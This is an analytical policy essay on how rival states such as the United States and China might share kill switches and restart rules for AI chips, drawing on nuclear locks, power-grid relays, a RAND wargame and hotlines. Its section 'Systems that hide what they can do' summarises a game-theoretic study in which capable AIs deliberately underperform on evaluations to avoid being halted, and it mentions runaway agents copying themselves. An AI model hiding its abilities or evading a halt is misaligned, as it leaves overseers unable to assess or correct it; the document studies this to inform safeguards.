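The United States stood to benefit if Soviet weapons were as hard to misuse as its own. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, *Foreign Affairs*, 2026) reports that American scientists shared information with the Soviet Union about technologies for preventing unauthorised nuclear use. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) identifies the technology as permissive action links (PALs) and gives the aim as reducing the risk of accidental or rogue launches. Neither account specifies how much technical detail reached Moscow. A general description would have been enough to give Soviet engineers the idea, while blueprints might have helped them understand American warheads.

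Washington was less forthcoming with China and Pakistan. RAND attributes this partly to a lack of earlier contact between experts. Such contact had made cooperation with the Soviet Union easier. American officials also feared that better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, raising the overall risk.

An AI kill switch could have the same effect. A government that is confident it can stop a system may give that system more dangerous work. RAND makes a similar argument about AI safety research in general, warning that China might put somewhat safer but still unreliable AI into military uses where it could spark a crisis. It suggests that the United States might do better to avoid technical cooperation and discuss topics such as risk management and incident reporting. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* supports sharing more technical methods,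 including how to set up safety tests and filter a model's output, but it rules out discussing safeguards that require access to a model's inner workings.

A shared switch would require more openness than either proposal allows. The Americans could tell the Soviets about PALs while keeping the details secret, because each country was locking its own weapons. But China would not put a lock on its most valuable chips unless its engineers could examine the whole design. Chinese suspicion would have some basis, since Aarne and Petrie note long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards.

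One way to address this distrust is to put two security processors on each chip, one made by each bloc, and to lock the chip whenever their outputs differ. Neither side could then use a hidden flaw in its own processor to evade the rules. But this is either-side control again, since either bloc's processor could stop the chip by giving a different output. A simple fault could also stop it. The second processor might also raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost.

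The nuclear comparison is weak in a more basic way, because a permissive action link (PAL) locks a weapon that no government has used in war since 1945. If the code never arrives in peacetime, the weapon stays in its bunker and nobody is worse off. But an AI system may be working constantly for hospitals and banks, so a lock that gets stuck shut still does damage. The United States also kept the codes to its own weapons, mainly as a safeguard against its own officers and allies, whereas a mutual kill switch would give a code to the main rival.

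Thor is a somewhat closer comparison, because two governments had to agree to launch the missiles. But they were allies, and they would have needed to agree only once, at the start of a war. If AI systems need the consent of two rival states to keep running, those states must agree every week for years, through trade disputes, elections and military crises.

### Signing the rules

Aarne and Petrie have worked out how rival states might share control of chips from month to month. Their scheme uses tamper-resistant flexHEG processors. A small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, would control the rules. The approvers might be the United States, China and a bloc of smaller states acting together. The scheme would work as follows:

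1. The manufacturer builds each approver's public key into the processor when it assembles the device.
2. The approvers negotiate a set of rules, and each signs the resulting software with its own secret key.
3. The chip's owner installs the update. The processor accepts it only if all the approvers have signed.
4. The update expires after a set time, perhaps three months, which a clock on the device measures. Early versions might last only a month so that engineers could correct mistakes quickly.
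5. Before the update expires, the owner must install either a new one or an extension of the old one. An extension might need the signatures of only a majority of approvers.
6. If neither arrives, the device locks down or falls back on a simple set of permanent rules.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that the rules must expire because owners could otherwise ignore any update they disliked. But expiry works slowly. Even if all the approvers signed an order to stop, an owner could keep using the old rules until they expired, which might take almost three months. An emergency stop would need something faster, such as the short operating licences already described.

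Unanimity protects each state from rules its rivals might write against it. It also lets the approver least worried about AI decide how strict the rules are. Adding approvers makes abuse less likely but raises the chance that one of them will block a rule the others think urgent.

### Hostage-holding and its remedies

When rules expire and every approver must sign the new ones, any approver can threaten to let all the chips lock down by refusing to sign. The threat is most dangerous from a state that has secretly found a way around the lock on its own chips, because its refusal would disable everyone else's chips while its own kept running. That state could also refuse to sign a fix for the flaw it had found.

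The simplest remedy is to let any single approver extend the current rules, so that no state can force a lockdown alone. But a state could then publicly sign stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that stricter rules existed. Other states would find this hard to rule out. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that proving an approver did not sign something would probably take evidence from every device containing its secret key.

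Requiring a majority to extend the rules would make secret extensions harder, since a cheating state would need accomplices. But with three approvers, any two could refuse an extension until the third gave them what they wanted.

Chips could instead report which rules they were running and block any return to old rules after installing new ones. A government might still claim that chips it had moved to a secret data centre were lost in transit. Another option is to keep each approver's secret key in a dedicated flexHEG, which would number every signature and block the signing of two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. A state that could break into its chips might also be able to break into its signing device.

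The approvers could also let a supermajority change the rules instead of requiring unanimity. No single state could then block a change, but a group of states could collude against another, for example by slowing down a type of chip that it mainly uses. Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to demand enough votes to block changes on their own, which would bring back much of the original problem.

A lockdown would be less frightening if chips could always fall back on some permitted computing, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes. Chips in small clusters with slow network connections might be allowed to run anything. Those in larger clusters might run only work that the approvers had permanently accepted, such as answering questions with a model they consider safe. A cruder version would let chips do any work, but more slowly.

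With a good baseline, hospitals could keep using an approved model while governments argued about the next one, and a threat to let the rules expire would be less effective. Aarne and Petrie warn that the baseline would be very hard to build into early flexHEGs, and that major states would still refuse to be shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely. A kill switch that left the baseline in place would also fail to stop a runaway AI that could work in small clusters, or slowly on throttled chips.

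States might also worry that their rivals will later use the system to impose harsher rules. A "ratchet" would prevent this by allowing the rules only to loosen. The easiest way to build one is to drop expiry and let owners decline updates, since owners would then install only the updates that gave them more freedom. But owners could also decline a fix for a security flaw, and the approvers could not tighten the rules after discovering a new danger, or add a kill switch they had left out at the start.

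Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the veto as it is, on the grounds that research with consequences for everyone should need the consent of every major state. They think this would be easier if the veto covered only chips used for research, while the chips that run finished systems followed baseline rules. A dispute would then stop the development of new AI but leave most daily services running, though the veto would not stop a finished system that had escaped.

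### Turning the systems back on

Aarne and Petrie say little about restarting after an emergency, but in their basic scheme the chips stay locked during a deadlock. If restarting requires unanimity, the most cautious or most obstructive state decides when the shutdown ends. Suppose that, a month after a false trip, each approver has a 10 per cent chance of still refusing to sign. The chance that the systems are still off is then 19 per cent with two approvers and 41 per cent with five.

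A state may refuse to approve a restart because it has not yet seen convincing evidence that the danger is over, or because it benefits from the delay. The other state may not be able to tell which. A restart could also stall when neither state objects, if a coup left nobody with clear authority to sign or a government lost its key. Restoring Fable 5 took 19 days with only one government and one company involved.

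A slow restart also makes either-side control harder to justify. In the earlier case with 10 real emergencies in 1,000 incidents, either-side control was worth having if a missed emergency was more than about 22 times as bad as a false trip. If a false trip stops AI services for one day, a missed emergency must be worse than losing about 22 days of service. If the systems stay off for a month, it must be worse than losing about 670 days, or nearly two years. An AI that threatened millions of lives would easily be that bad, but a serious accident at one company might not be.

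Governments that expected a month-long outage would probably hesitate to call for a shutdown. If this raised each government's chance of failing to act in a real emergency from 30 to 50 per cent, the systems would stay on in 25 per cent of emergencies if either government could stop them alone, and in 75 per cent if both had to agree.

Letting the owner restart alone would avoid deadlock, but it would make the rival's power to stop a runaway system of little use, because the owner could turn the system back on before anyone had found out what went wrong. As a compromise, either state could order a stop of, say, three days, but both would have to agree to extend it. This would limit the harm from a mistaken stop if the agreement also kept a state from ordering one stop after another. But in a real emergency, an owner who disagreed about the danger could wait three days and restart the system.

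Restarting in stages might work better. Aarne and Petrie describe a case in which a major incident convinces governments that advanced AI is dangerous but leaves them unsure how dangerous. The governments pause all frontier research and bring in new chips that block any large computation the approvers haven't specifically allowed. These chips go first to data centres that run approved models. Research moves to the new chips later, as the approvers allow more kinds of work.

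Rivals could then resume the uses they both considered safe without first settling the hardest cases. But under a ratchet, they could never withdraw a permission they had given, so a cautious state would have good reason to withhold its signature, and the restart could take years.

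## What sets off a shutdown, and how false alarms arise

Two states that share a kill switch also need to agree on a trigger, the condition or evidence that calls for a shutdown. They will rarely be certain that an emergency is real, so they have to agree on how likely it must be before they shut anything down.

### How sure a government needs to be

Let p be the probability that the emergency is real, C_f the cost of a false trip and C_m the cost of a missed one, meaning the extra harm that a timely shutdown would have prevented. A government that trips the switch expects to lose (1 − p) × C_f, since the stoppage is wasted only if nothing was wrong. A government that waits expects to lose p × C_m. Tripping is the better choice when the second figure is larger than the first, which works out as:

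p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

Suppose both governments put the harm from a missed emergency at 100. One makes little use of AI and would lose 2 from a needless shutdown, so it should trip the switch once the probability of an emergency passes about 2 per cent. The other runs banks, factories and parts of its army on AI and would lose 20, so it should wait until the probability passes about 17 per cent. If experts from both countries agree that the probability is 10 per cent, the first government wants a shutdown and the second refuses, even though both are honest and have the same evidence.

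The 2 per cent threshold applies if either state can trip the switch alone, and the 17 per cent threshold applies if both must consent. A state that would gain from its rival's stoppage has a negative C_f, so it would trip the switch without any evidence.

The threshold also depends on how long the systems stay off. If the stoppage lasts three times as long and raises the second state's C_f to 60, its threshold rises to 37.5 per cent, so a short stop that is easy to reverse needs much weaker evidence than a long one. Fear of a missed emergency lowers the threshold. A government that thinks a missed emergency might kill everyone could set C_m at 10,000, and with a C_f of 20 its threshold should then be 0.2 per cent.

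The two governments may also disagree about the probability that an emergency is real. Suppose an alarm is 50 times as likely to go off in a real emergency as in a harmless incident. A government that expects one incident in 1,000 to be a real emergency should put the probability at about 5 per cent after hearing the alarm. One that expects one in 100 should put it at about 34 per cent.

### Leaving it to leaders or fixing it in advance

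A shutdown can have a discretionary trigger, where leaders look at the evidence and decide whether to shut the systems down, or an automatic one, where the two sides agree on a condition beforehand and equipment shuts the systems down when it occurs.

Governments can probably agree on a condition more easily before an incident, when neither knows whose system will fail. The two states in the example might then settle on a threshold of, say, 8 per cent. During a crisis, one of them would be arguing to save its most valuable system. An automatic trigger is also faster, and it stops officials from gambling on regaining control.

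No instrument measures the probability of an emergency directly, so the two sides would have to choose a measurable proxy. The equipment would act on that proxy even in situations its designers had not foreseen. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its own agents is a compromise, because staff can override an alarm if they show that it is false. Between rival states, the owner of the system would have to show that an alarm was false, and the other state would have to believe it.

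Electricity companies have used automatic triggers across national borders for decades, so there is a record of how they behave.

### How a power grid protects itself

Mains electricity is an alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. Its frequency is 50 cycles a second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe and 60 in the United States. All the large generators on a connected grid turn in step, so the frequency is the same everywhere on it, as EPRG (2024), an energy research group at Cambridge University, explains. Generation has to match consumption at every moment. If a big power station fails, the other generators make up the shortfall from the energy of their own rotation. This slows them down, and the frequency falls across the whole grid. The grid's defences then work in stages:

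1. Governors on the turbines respond to the drop in speed and increase the power output.
2. If the frequency keeps falling, relays (automatic switches) cut off blocks of customers until consumption matches supply again. Engineers call this under-frequency load shedding.
3. If one part of the grid falls out of step with the rest, large currents surge back and forth between them and can damage generators. Loss-of-synchronism protection opens the lines that connect the two parts.
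4. Each part then runs as an island, with its own frequency, and has to balance its own supply and demand.
5. To rejoin the islands, operators bring their frequencies and voltages into line before closing the connecting lines.

Load shedding happens in steps, so that a small problem leads to a small cut. Under the Texas rules in ERCOT's *Underfrequency Load Shedding* (2007), relays dropped 5 per cent of the load at 59.3 Hz, another 10 per cent at 58.9 Hz and a further 10 per cent at 58.5 Hz. The rules required a survey every year, before the peak-demand season, to check that each local network company had enough relays to shed its share.

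A relay of this kind works without anyone knowing why the frequency has dropped. A storm, a faulty valve and a saboteur all produce the same reading and call for the same first response.

### The European split of 4 November 2006

UCTE's *Interim Report* (2006) ranks that evening's disturbance as the most severe in the history of the continental European grid, whose operators UCTE represented. It began with a shipyard's plan to move the cruise ship *Norwegian Pearl* down the river Ems to the sea. The German grid operator E.ON Netz agreed to switch off a high-voltage line so the ship could pass, and the shipyard then asked to go three hours earlier. According to UCTE's *Final Report*, E.ON told the neighbouring operators about the change only at 19:00 that evening, too late to reduce the power that traders had already booked across the Dutch border. Its staff judged from experience, without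 a calculation, that the grid could still survive one failure elsewhere, and they switched the line off at about 21:39.

Power then shifted onto other lines, including one that joined E.ON's grid to that of another German operator, RWE. The relay at E.ON's end of this line would trip at 3,000 amperes, and the one at RWE's end at 2,100. E.ON said its dispatchers had not known about the lower figure, while RWE said it had supplied the figure years before and mentioned it again by telephone that evening.

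At 22:10 E.ON's dispatchers changed the connections at a substation, expecting the current on the line to fall by about 80 amperes. Instead, the current rose by 67 amperes, and two seconds later the line tripped at RWE's end. Other lines then overloaded and tripped. About 15 seconds after the first trip, the grid had split into three disconnected parts.

The western island, which stretched from Portugal to Croatia, had lost almost 9,000 megawatts of imports. Its frequency fell to about 49 Hz in eight seconds. Relays cut off about 17,000 megawatts of demand, and more than 15 million households lost power. Only about 9,000 megawatts of that cut made up for the lost imports. Much of the rest was needed because wind turbines and small heat-and-power plants had also disconnected, removing another 10,900 megawatts of supply. The rules generally required them to stay connected only down to 49.5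 Hz. Their owners had set them to disconnect at a level that made sense for protecting one small plant, but because thousands of plants did so, nearly twice as many customers lost power.

The north-eastern island had the opposite problem, with a surplus of more than 10,000 megawatts and a frequency that peaked at about 51.4 Hz. Wind turbines there also tripped, which reduced the surplus, but a few minutes later they reconnected automatically and pushed the frequency up again. An AI agreement would also need to guard against this, because a system that restarts by itself when a reading looks normal could undo the shutdown.

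Operators rejoined the islands 38 minutes after the split, following several failed attempts by staff who could see only part of the grid. Supply was back to normal across Europe in under two hours. UCTE concluded that the automatic trips had prevented a blackout of the whole continent. This seems right, because no person could have intervened in those eight seconds.

If either state could trip the kill switch, a mismatch in settings like the one between E.ON and RWE would be hard to avoid. The connection would be cut when the lower of the two settings was reached, and the other state might learn what that setting was only afterwards.

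### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The automatic defences did much worse in Spain and Portugal, because engineers had designed them for a different kind of failure. The blackout there was the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association that succeeded UCTE.

Unlike frequency, voltage varies from place to place on a grid. Power plants help hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which moves back and forth in the lines without doing any work. Shortly after noon, operators had calmed two oscillations in the Spanish grid with measures that also raised the voltage. Many renewable plants could not adjust to voltage changes, and some conventional plants were absorbing less reactive power than the rules required.

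At 12:32:57 an overvoltage relay disconnected a transformer near Granada that was feeding 355 megawatts into the grid. The voltage on the transformer's high-voltage side was 417.9 kilovolts, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). Spain's upper limit was 435 kilovolts, so the trip looks false judging by the main grid's voltage, although the voltage on the plant's side of the transformer may have been higher.

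The grid then had one fewer plant absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose and more plants disconnected to prevent damage. Another 727 megawatts disconnected 19 seconds later, and 928 more about a second after that. By 12:33:19 the peninsula had lost synchronism with the rest of Europe, and two seconds later its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

In Spain's April blackout, load shedding started as planned but could not stop the collapse. Cutting off customers makes up for lost generation, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which raises their voltage. Spain's energy ministry thinks the load shedding may have made the voltage surge worse, according to PV Tech's *Investigation finds renewables not responsible for Spain's April blackout*.

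Some generators should have stayed connected. The Government of Spain (2025) called several disconnections apparently improper, and the grid operator Red Eléctrica (2026), citing ENTSO-E's panel, counts at least nine incorrect ones. Red Eléctrica has an interest in blaming the generators, since the government's report also questioned whether the operator had scheduled enough plants to control the voltage. But the panel independently found that many protection settings broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs.

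The trips at the border worked better. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* credits protective devices with keeping the loss of synchronism from spreading deeper into Europe. Other countries kept their power, apart from a brief disruption in a small part of southern France.

### The Baltic states leave the Russian-run grid

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania show that adversaries can share a grid, at least for a while. The three countries stayed on the Russian-run grid for more than 30 years after regaining independence, including almost three years of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Controllers in Moscow managed the grid's frequency. In July 2024 the Baltic grid operators gave notice that they would leave. On 8 February 2025 they disconnected the last lines to Russia and Belarus, ran their grid on its own for about a day, and joined the continental European grid on 9 February, all without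 a blackout.

Russia and the Baltic states each had some reason to keep the frequency of their shared grid steady, because a serious disturbance could have reached their own customers. Russia had a further reason, because its exclave Kaliningrad was connected to the Russian grid through Lithuania. The Baltic governments still feared that Moscow might one day cut them off, and they spent years building the lines and equipment they needed to leave. If rival states agreed to a kill switch on AI chips, the more dependent one might likewise keep to the agreement while working on a way out.

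### What AI lacks

Engineers in Vilnius and Moscow could read the same grid frequency from an ordinary wall socket without trusting each other. No single number measures how far an AI system has escaped control. States could agree on substitutes, such as copies running on outside computers, or a system that keeps working after its operators have told it to stop. But each substitute would miss some emergencies, and the best evidence would often be in the logs of the company that had lost control. The Iberian blackout shows the risk of relying on any one measure, since the load-shedding relays responded correctly to the falling frequency while voltage problems were causing the grid to collapse.

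Members of a power grid also share the danger. An operator that ignores a falling frequency will soon lose its own supply, whereas a runaway AI might damage one country and leave the other unharmed. A coupled shutdown would impose losses on both states, but it wouldn't make the original emergency any more urgent for the unharmed state.

Storms and faults trip power lines all the time, so engineers have a long record to use in adjusting their settings, yet they still got important ones wrong in 2006 and 2025. AI emergencies are new and few, so nobody has the data to work out how often a given alarm would be false, and AI systems change so fast that last year's record might not apply. Joint drills could provide some practice, though UCTE found that even the German, Dutch and other operators, who were allies, did not commonly train together.

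Staged tripping would be the easiest feature for AI agreements to copy, and Gruetzemacher's series of increasingly severe steps already resembles it. Each step could have its own threshold. Isolating a system causes little disruption, so it might make sense at a probability of 2 per cent, while closing a whole group of data centres would require much stronger evidence. Staging would help less against an AI that could copy itself elsewhere during the first stage.

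### A runaway system, an enemy or a criminal

Unlike grid relays, which can ignore the cause of a disturbance, governments usually can't ignore what caused a cyberattack, as RAND found in a simulation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of the two-hour exercise, called "Robot Insurgency", held over two months from spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 Americans, all current and former officials or policy analysts, played the president's senior security advisers responding to an imaginary cyberattack.

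The exercise had two turns. In the first, a huge cyberattack struck driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading around the world and taking over factories, for no known reason.

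The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed:

- If China had done it, they saw an act of war and wanted to move forces to forestall a Chinese attack elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China.
- If a runaway AI had done it, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks and stop the agents spreading.

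The first response would rule out the third, because a government that mobilised against China on a wrong guess would lose the partner it most needed. China might also reasonably take the mobilisation as the start of a war. Players who feared further attacks tended to favour more aggressive action, so uncertainty by itself raised the danger.

The players named several steps that made sense whoever was to blame: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps are the closest thing in the exercise to a grid relay, and an automatic trigger could reasonably start by isolating data centres.

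Attribution still matters for a wider shutdown, because the harm done by a false alarm depends on who is behind the attack. Suppose American officials think there is a 30 per cent chance that a runaway AI is responsible, a 60 per cent chance that China is and a 10 per cent chance that criminals are. If a needless shutdown of American AI does 20 units of harm and a missed emergency does 100, the expected harm is 14 from shutting down and 30 from waiting, so they should shut down. But if China is attacking, America may need its AI for defence, and a shutdown might do 60 units of harm. The expected harm from shutting down is then 0.6 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 38, so they should wait. Better evidence about who is responsible could reverse either decision.

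Such evidence may come too late. More than 75 people worked on Spain's investigation into whether a cyberattack had caused the blackout, and the government took 49 days to report that it had found no sign of one. Some data never arrived, and Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* noted that the reasons for two of the early trips were still unknown. The European panel published its final report almost 11 months after the blackout. The investigations took this long even though the collapse lasted about half a minute, the network was full of measuring instruments, and no adversary was trying to hide anything.

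The players also doubted that the United States could carry out a shutdown. They did not know which systems to turn off first or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Some thought the switches would have to be physical parts of the machines, since compromised software might ignore a command. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had in the second turn.

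Four short exercises can show what experienced people worry about, but not how a real government would behave. One group was mostly junior analysts and had no current or former top officials. All four groups played only the American side. A Chinese group given the same attack might have suspected Washington first, and nobody tested what would happen if each side waited for the other to prove its innocence. The scenario also gave the players a firm answer after a week, which real investigators might not get.

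### Systems that hide what they can do

A power line cannot change its behaviour to stay below a relay's setting, but a capable AI might. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, proves a result about this in a simple game between an AI and the people who decide whether to halt it. The game makes these assumptions:

- An AI is highly capable with probability μ. Separately, it has a probability π of being misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with those of the people in charge.
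- A highly capable AI either shows its capability in an evaluation or hides it, at a cost ζ to itself. Evaluators detect the hiding with probability η, and then know that the AI is highly capable.
- The people halt the AI or let it continue. Halting gives everyone 0, and continuing is worth V to the AI.
- People gain M from continuing with a less capable AI and A from continuing with a capable, aligned one. With a capable, misaligned one they get B, which is negative.
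- The average result of continuing with a highly capable AI, (1 − π)A + πB, is also negative, so people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable.
- Highly capable AIs are not too common.

An AI that shows its capability is halted and receives 0. If it hides the capability, evaluators catch it with probability η, and hiding lowers its expected return by ζ. If V is the value to the AI of continuing to run, hiding gives it an expected return of (1 − η)V − ζ, so it does better by hiding whenever ζ is less than (1 − η)V. If V is 10 and evaluators catch 30 per cent of the AIs that hide, a capable AI should hide as long as ζ is less than 7. If they catch 90 per cent, it should hide only if ζ is less than 1.

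People let an apparently weak AI continue because most such AIs really are weak. Suppose continuing is worth 5 to people if the AI is weak, 10 if it is highly capable and aligned, and −50 if it is highly capable and misaligned. If 30 per cent of AIs are misaligned, continuing with a highly capable one is worth −8 on average. If evaluations catch 30 per cent of the highly capable AIs that hide their ability, people should still trust a weak result as long as fewer than about 47 per cent of AIs are highly capable. When the true share is 20 per cent, people would get an average of 4 from honest evaluations, and hiding cuts this to about 2.9. Above 47 per cent, people can no longer trust a weak result, and the game has no equilibrium in which each player sticks to one definite choice.

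The aligned AIs also hide their capabilities, because they face the same halt as the misaligned ones. Evaluators who catch an AI hiding therefore learn that it is capable, but not whether it is dangerous. A kill switch triggered by capability, such as a score on a hacking test, could lead AIs to score low on purpose and make the test unreliable.

The proof is sound given its assumptions, the most doubtful of which is that the AI cares about continuing. If developers could train a system to be indifferent to a halt and to the results of its work, V would be close to zero and the system would have too little reason to hide its abilities. Mohseni points out that people can already make language models deliberately underperform on capability tests. This shows that models can hide their abilities, but not that they would choose to.

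The model also treats an AI caught hiding the same as an honest one. If being caught carried a further penalty F, an AI would gain from hiding only if (1 − η)V − ηF were greater than ζ. With V at 10, a detection rate of 30 per cent and a penalty of 30, the left side is −2, so a capable AI would show its capability even if ζ were zero. It is hard to say what further penalty could apply to a system that already faces a permanent halt, but pausing honest systems briefly and hiders permanently might work.

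Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone. If aligned systems could keep running by proving their alignment, they would have a reason to show what they can do. There is no reliable way to prove alignment yet. Until there is, states could tie the trigger to conduct, such as a system copying itself without permission, although a capable system might learn to hide that too.

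Mohseni also recommends choosing monitors from outside the population of AIs they watch, because detection would weaken if misaligned systems spread among the monitors. Companies that use their own models to watch their own agents run this risk. A rival state would be a natural source of outside monitors, if the owner of the AIs were willing to give them access.

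## Hotlines and incident channels

Suppose China believes that an American AI has escaped, and stops signing the licences for American chips. Data centres across the United States shut down over the next few days. If China has told the United States nothing, American officials may take the shutdowns for the start of a war. A communication channel can make it less likely that one government misreads the other's actions, though it can't stop an AI system.

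Before tripping the switch, China could use the channel to describe what it has seen and ask the Americans to shut the system down themselves, which might make tripping it unnecessary. During a trip, China could explain which systems it is stopping and for how long, and the Americans could explain why their forces are on alert. Afterwards the two sides could compare evidence and agree that the danger is over, which they have to do anyway if a restart needs both signatures.

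### The line between Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took about 12 hours to reach President Kennedy. Two days later Khrushchev broadcast his offer to withdraw the missiles on Moscow radio, because that was quicker. On 20 June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum in Geneva to set up a direct link for emergencies, which opened that August.

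It was never a red telephone. The designers chose written messages, which give leaders time to think and translators time to get the words right. A message from Washington travelled like this:

1. An operator at the Pentagon typed it in English on a teleprinter, a typewriter connected to a telegraph line.
2. A machine scrambled each character with a random one from a punched tape, which the operators used only once.
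3. The scrambled text went by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio link through Tangier served as a reserve.
4. A matching tape in Moscow unscrambled the text, and Soviet translators put it into Russian.

Each government made the tapes for its own outgoing messages and delivered copies to the other. Neither had to reveal its secret codes, and a readable message showed that the sender held the right tape. A channel for AI emergencies would need a similar way to verify the sender, because AI can now imitate an official's voice or writing. It would also have to run on equipment that an escaped system could not reach.

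Moscow first used the link in earnest on 5 June 1967, the day war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The two governments exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and killed 34 of its crew. An American aircraft carrier sent planes towards the ship, and Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war. President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, the planes were going only to investigate, and asked him to tell the others concerned. Kosygin passed the message to Egypt.

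This is close to what a government would need to say after an AI escape, but Johnson had the advantage that Soviet ships were following the American fleet, so Moscow could see for itself where the planes went. Kosygin also used the link on 10 June to warn that the Soviet Union might take military action unless Israel stopped its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved the American fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

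The 1963 memorandum let the leaders decide what counted as an emergency. A September 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents was more specific. It required each side to notify the other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The weapon's owner also had to do everything it could to make it harmless or destroy it. Applied to AI systems, these terms would roughly amount to an agreement to use national kill switches and tell the rival about it.

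### Routine notices

Leaders are a poor choice for everyday messages. In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, which began work the following year. The American centre was in the State Department and the Soviet one in the Defence Ministry. Their staff exchange notices in fixed formats at any hour, without involving a president. For example, a 1988 agreement requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, so that a test is not mistaken for an attack.

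The same practice would suit a kill switch, which engineers would have to test. A state planning to switch off a large data centre for a drill could tell its rival the day before. Regular notices would also show that the equipment worked and that someone was reading the messages.

Missile launch notices have outlasted some arms control treaties. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals. It stopped sending the information that treaty required but said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under the 1988 agreement. Both sides have reason to keep these notices, since neither gains if the other mistakes a test for an attack.

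The centres have worked less well for accusations. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use them also for warnings about cyberattacks. Shortly before the 2016 presidential election, the Obama administration used them to warn Moscow against interfering. The message arrived, but Russia denied responsibility, and a better channel would hardly have changed that.

### Warnings that failed to arrive

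On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks before, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. On their screens, the rocket looked like a missile from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Yeltsin, whose aides activated the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear strike. Within minutes it was clear that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Experts disagree about how close this came to disaster. Like Norway's notice, an AI warning would do little good if it reached China's foreign ministry but not the officers defending military networks.

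One remedy is to put officers from both countries in the same room. For a few weeks around New Year 2000, Russian officers sat beside Americans at a temporary centre in Colorado because the two countries feared that the millennium computer bug might cause false missile warnings. That June, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow, where both sides would share data from their warning systems. It never opened; negotiations stalled over who would pay taxes on the equipment and who would be liable if something went wrong, and then relations soured.

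The American and Chinese defence ministries set up a telephone link in 2008, but China has not always agreed to talk. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon immediately asked for a call between Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin and his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. The Chinese defence ministry refused, and later said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

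Some Chinese officials have compared crisis lines to seat belts that encourage people to speed. They argue that American ships and aircraft could operate closer to China if Washington knew that a phone call would smooth over any accident. American officials had the same worry about helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons. This worry gives Beijing a reason to leave a line unanswered even when the equipment works, and a reckless AI laboratory would seem to deserve this kind of protection even less than a spy plane.

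### When a costless message is worth believing

Even a message that arrives may be false. Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked on arrival. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, who set out the standard theory in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), found that cheap talk can carry information if the sender and receiver want similar enough things, and that it carries less as their interests move apart.

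Suppose an American AI escapes, and the severity of the incident is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. Only Washington knows it. China wants its response to match the severity, so it would want a response of 60 to an incident of 60. Washington wants a response 10 points milder, because it hopes to save its system. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it wanted.

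If China believed exact figures, Washington would report 50 when the truth was 60. China knows this and would stop believing exact figures. The most that Washington can credibly convey is one of two grades:

- "Minor" for anything up to 70. China assumes the average for that range and responds at 35.
- "Serious" for anything above 70. China responds at 85.

Washington has no reason to lie about the grade. At a severity of 80, it would like a response of 70, and 85 is closer to that than 35 is. But a detailed ten-point scale for AI incidents would be a waste of effort, since the sender would distort its reports and make most of the distinctions meaningless. Five grades could survive if the two governments' wishes differed by only 2 points, but China would learn nothing from the messages if the gap were 25 or more. It is also always possible that the receiver ignores every message, which leaves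 the sender no reason to choose its words carefully.

The most important message in an emergency is "Our system has escaped; do not read this as an attack." A government that had lost control of its AI would send it, but so would one that had attacked on purpose and wanted its victim to hesitate.

Suppose Chinese officials see a 30 per cent chance that an incident is an attack, and would prepare to retaliate at anything over 20 per cent. If attackers always send the same message that an innocent state would, receiving it leaves the estimate at 30 per cent, and China prepares to retaliate. If only half of attackers sent it, the estimate would fall to about 18 per cent and China would wait. But the attackers who stayed silent would then do better by sending the message too, which would return the estimate to 30 per cent.

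An attacker might stay silent if it wanted its victim to know who was responsible, perhaps to force a concession, or if it feared being caught in a lie. If the lie gains it a delay worth 20 units and exposure would lose it 50, lying is worthwhile only when the chance of exposure is below 40 per cent. But attribution can be slow, and the penalty matters little to a government that expects to win before it is exposed. Actions that would harm a liar's own interests, such as destroying the system, are more convincing than words.

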